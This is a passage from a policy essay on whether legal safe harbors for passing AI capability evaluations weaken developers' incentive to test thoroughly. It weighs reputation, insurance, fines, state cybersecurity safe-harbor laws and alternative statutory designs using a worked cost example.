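Developers also have a commercial reason to find out how well their models can perform, because they sell that performance. A harness that makes a model better at writing software may also make it better at breaking into software. If the product team has already built the harness, the safety team can use it with little extra work.

Suppose this cut the price of the deep test in the example from $15 million to $5 million. A developer with a 20% chance of paying for missed dangers would then choose the deep test, because its expected total cost would be $16 million, compared with $17 million for the basic test. With complete protection, the developer would still choose the basic test, which would cost $5 million in total, compared with $14 million for the deep test, because the deep test would find more dangers that the developer would have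 to fix. Cheaper testing therefore makes a small risk of liability more effective, but it cannot replace liability.

Concern for its reputation could give the developer some of the same incentive to test that liability does. If a disaster would cost it $300 million in lost business, it would choose the middle test, just as it would if it faced a 30% chance of paying the damages. It would choose the deep test only if it expected a disaster to cost it more than $600 million in lost business.

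This reputational pressure depends on who gets hurt. Weil observes that users who are harmed can switch to a competitor, but outsiders have no business to withdraw. The patients in the hospital case were not the developer's customers. News of the attack could still drive customers away if the public knew which model the criminal had used, but victims of malware may never find out that the attacker used AI. Concern for reputation should therefore protect a chatbot's users better than it protects strangers from hidden misuse.

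Logue treats fear of losing reputation as a form of regulation, alongside taxes, agency rules and lawsuits. If one of these already makes a company bear the full cost of the harm it causes, adding another is wasteful and may lead to too much caution. On this view, legal protection would not weaken testing if the fear of losing reputation were strong enough, which seems unlikely in the hospital case.

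### Whether insurers would demand better tests

Insurers might seem well placed to demand thorough testing, since they pay when something goes wrong. American officials once hoped insurers would improve cybersecurity in the same way. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the Department of Homeland Security invited experts in October 2012 to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked and to charge less to companies that adopted them. They also expected insurers to adapt faster than regulators, because insurers revise their policies every year.

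The market grew, but insurers did little to make their customers more secure. Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons:

- **Data.** Companies did not report many incidents, and attackers kept changing their methods. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, the increase took insurers by surprise.
- **Assessment.** Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even though it had forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts.
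- **Pricing.** Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid much the same as before.

Schwarcz and Wolff add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the lawyers insurers supplied after an incident sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might use the record. This made it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards worked. Ramakrishnan describes a similar concealment problem for AI developers.

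Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with many AI risks because past incidents are few, models change quickly, and most insurers lack the staff to examine the models. Customers also prefer insurers that ask fewer questions. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and may become common enough for insurers to model.

If an insurer in the worked example paid for all the harm and based the premium on revenue, the developer would owe the same premium whichever test it ran. Its other costs would be $5 million, $12 million and $24 million, as they are under complete legal protection, so it would choose the basic test. Unlike a safe harbor, this insurance would compensate victims, but it would do no more to encourage testing.

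This evidence suggests that insurers would not replace the incentive that a safe harbor removes. But if liability already does little to improve safety once insurance spreads the cost, a safe harbor removes less of an incentive than Weil and Arnold suppose. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests, instead of relying on liability.

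Weil and Arnold are more hopeful about liability but agree that insurance cannot replace it. A company that will never have to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to insure against it. If a state made insurance compulsory while protecting companies from lawsuits, premiums would no longer reflect the risk.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reads the history of cyber insurance more favourably, crediting insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts may be right, because an insurer can demand a simple precaution more easily than it can check whether a company has applied it well. Requiring companies to test a model is simple, but judging the quality of elicitation takes the kind of technical work that cyber insurers mostly avoided.

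In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare the risk from AI with the risk of fire in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where insurance rewarded safer buildings. All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also have relevant expertise, since Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR. An AI insurer with testing skills and only a few very large clients might find it worthwhile to examine each model closely, which a cyber insurer with thousands of clients could not do. However, the AI insurer would still have few past disasters from which to calculate a premium.

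Another employee of the company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, names Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch as competitors and leaves open whether insurers will spread good practice or merely help clients escape liability.

Established insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. An exclusion could strengthen a developer's incentive to test, because the developer would have to pay any damages itself. But it would leave victims worse off if the developer could not pay them.

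### Whether fines would make up the difference

If the developer is completely protected from lawsuits, the deep test in the example costs it $19 million more than the basic one. A regulator could still persuade the developer to choose the deep test if the expected fine for running only the basic test were more than $19 million.

California's fines are too small to deter a developer from choosing the basic test. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million, even for a major incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer certain to pay that penalty would still save $18 million by choosing the basic test. And because SB 53 requires a developer only to follow its own framework, running a basic test may not break the law.

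Europe's fines are large enough in principle to make the deep test cheaper. A developer with annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or $600 million. A 4% chance of paying that amount would have an expected cost of $24 million, which is enough. But the European Commission would first have to recognise that the elicitation was weak.

### Evidence from cybersecurity safe harbors

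Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act is a useful precedent because it gives companies an affirmative defense for following a recognised security framework, such as NIST's. The defense applies to tort claims that blame a data breach on a company's poor security. To qualify, the company must have maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to the framework. When the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

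Other states have copied parts of this approach. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages. Utah's law, also from 2021, provides a broader defense, but a company loses it if the breach was caused by a threat it knew about and did not address within a reasonable time.

These statutes answer some of the critics' objections. Ohio's one-year rule stops companies from relying on an old framework indefinitely, and Utah's exception stops them from ignoring dangers they have found. But frameworks such as NIST's describe how to organise security without specifying how hard a company should look for weaknesses, and that is the main problem with AI evaluations.

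The statutes' wording cannot show whether they made companies more careful or less. Researchers would need to compare similar companies before and after such a law, and in states with and without one. Breach counts alone would be misleading because they also depend on what attackers do and which breaches companies notice. Many companies operate across state lines, so one state's legal defense may have little effect on their security spending. Schwarcz and Wolff's history does not answer the question either, because it covers liability and insurance rather than these defenses.

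Even a good result from Ohio might not carry over to frontier AI. A safe harbor can encourage a small business with no security programme to adopt one, but it can also leave a careful business with no reason to do more. The encouragement may be valuable where many companies do almost nothing. It matters less among a handful of AI developers that already test their models, so the lack of incentive to do more would matter more there.

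The strongest AI proposals provide no direct evidence of how developers would behave, because none has taken effect. The affirmative defense was removed from California's SB 813 while the bill was still pending, and Illinois has not passed SB 3444. The prediction that AI developers would stop at the required minimum is therefore based on economic reasoning and experience in other industries.

### Drafting protection that rewards better testing

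A legislature can choose whether legal protection depends only on passing the required evaluations. Protection did depend only on passing under SB 3444, and largely did under the first version of SB 813, but it does not where a pass is merely evidence of care.

**A duty of up-to-date elicitation.** A statute could protect only developers that tested with the best methods reasonably available, including tools as good as a likely attacker's. In the hospital case, the developer would lose its protection if the criminal's tools were already in common use when it ran the test. This addresses both weak tests and the indifference to effort. But courts would have to hear experts argue about the quality of the test, which is much of what a safe harbor is meant to avoid. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of accepted harnesses and settings and revising it often.

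In the example, protecting only the deep test would lead developers to choose it whenever *q* was above 40%, compared with 60% under ordinary liability. If *q* is 50%, this protection could reduce victims' expected uncompensated loss from $15 million to $10 million. Without it, the developer chooses the middle test, and victims can expect $30 million in harm and $15 million in compensation. With it, the developer chooses the deep test, and victims can expect $10 million in harm and no compensation. A legislature might reasonably find it unfair that the people who are still injured would get nothing.

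Legal protection could lapse after a fixed period, such as six months, or as soon as the developer updates the model or someone publishes a much better elicitation method. Event-based triggers are more precise, because a breakthrough can make a test obsolete within weeks, but they are harder to apply, because someone must decide which discoveries count. Retesting works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can add safeguards later. If the developer has published the model's weights, a new test may reveal a danger that the developer can no longer remove.

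A developer that hid a failed test should lose the legal protection it would otherwise get from a successful one. The fraud exceptions for drugs showed that such a rule can be hard to enforce. The rule also doesn't cover a developer that never ran the better test, so it needs to be paired with a duty of good elicitation.

Passing the mandated evaluation could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The injured person could rebut it by showing that a test using tools available at the time would probably have found the danger. Better testing would then lower the developer's chance of having to pay damages, as in the last row of the first table.

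ALEC, an organisation that drafts model bills for state legislators, offers a compliance defense with a much narrower exception. Under one option in its *Regulatory Compliance Congruity with Liability Act*, a plaintiff seeking to overcome the defense must clearly show that the regulations were "wholly inadequate" to protect the public from the harm. That exception concerns the quality of the rules, so a developer could keep its defense by doing only what a mediocre rule required.

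A well-worded presumption would still fail if few experts were willing to testify against developers, because developers would then be less likely to have to pay. Suppose the chance of paying were only 30% after a basic test, 20% after a middle one and 5% after a deep one. The expected costs would be $23 million, $18 million and $24.5 million, so the developer would choose the middle test. A developer would choose the deep test only if its chance of paying started high enough and fell with better testing.

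Ramakrishnan's proposal would impose extra damages on developers that fail to hire competent independent evaluators. This would raise the cost of weak testing instead of rewarding good testing. The competence requirement is important because without it, a developer could avoid the extra damages by hiring a cheap evaluator to run the basic test.

Ramakrishnan also suggests penalties, or personal liability for executives, when a developer causes a catastrophe after omitting a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, if that precaution would plausibly have prevented it. Applied to testing, this would let the most careful developer set the standard for the others without any official updating a rule. But it might make careful developers less willing to publish their methods, or lead rivals to press them to do less.

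The next table shows the developer's expected costs in the example under some of these rules. It assumes that the extra damages double what a developer owes after a basic test without outside evaluators, and that the price of the other two tests includes outside evaluators.

| Rule | Choice if *q* is 0.5 | Choice if *q* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Middle, $27m | Basic, $17m |
| Any pass brings full protection | Basic, $5m | Basic, $5m |
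| Only the deep test brings full protection | Deep, $24m | Basic, $17m |
| Extra damages, no protection | Middle, $27m | Middle, $18m |
| Extra damages, and protection for the deep test only | Deep, $24m | Middle, $18m |

Offering legal protection for the deep test persuades developers to run it only if they face enough risk from lawsuits without that protection. When *q* is 20%, a developer would rather risk being sued than pay for the deep test. Adding extra damages leads it to choose the middle test, but not the deep one. To get the deep test in that case, a legislature would have to require it directly or make it easier for injured people to trace the harm and prove their claims.

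These rules have little effect on a developer that could not pay the damages anyway. Ramakrishnan warns that liability may even make such a company more reckless. If it has already caused a disaster that will bankrupt it when the case ends, it may release a more powerful model in the meantime, hoping to earn enough to survive. Extra damages would not deter it, and it could not count on a safe harbor for harm it had already caused, but a regulator with the power to block the release could stop it.
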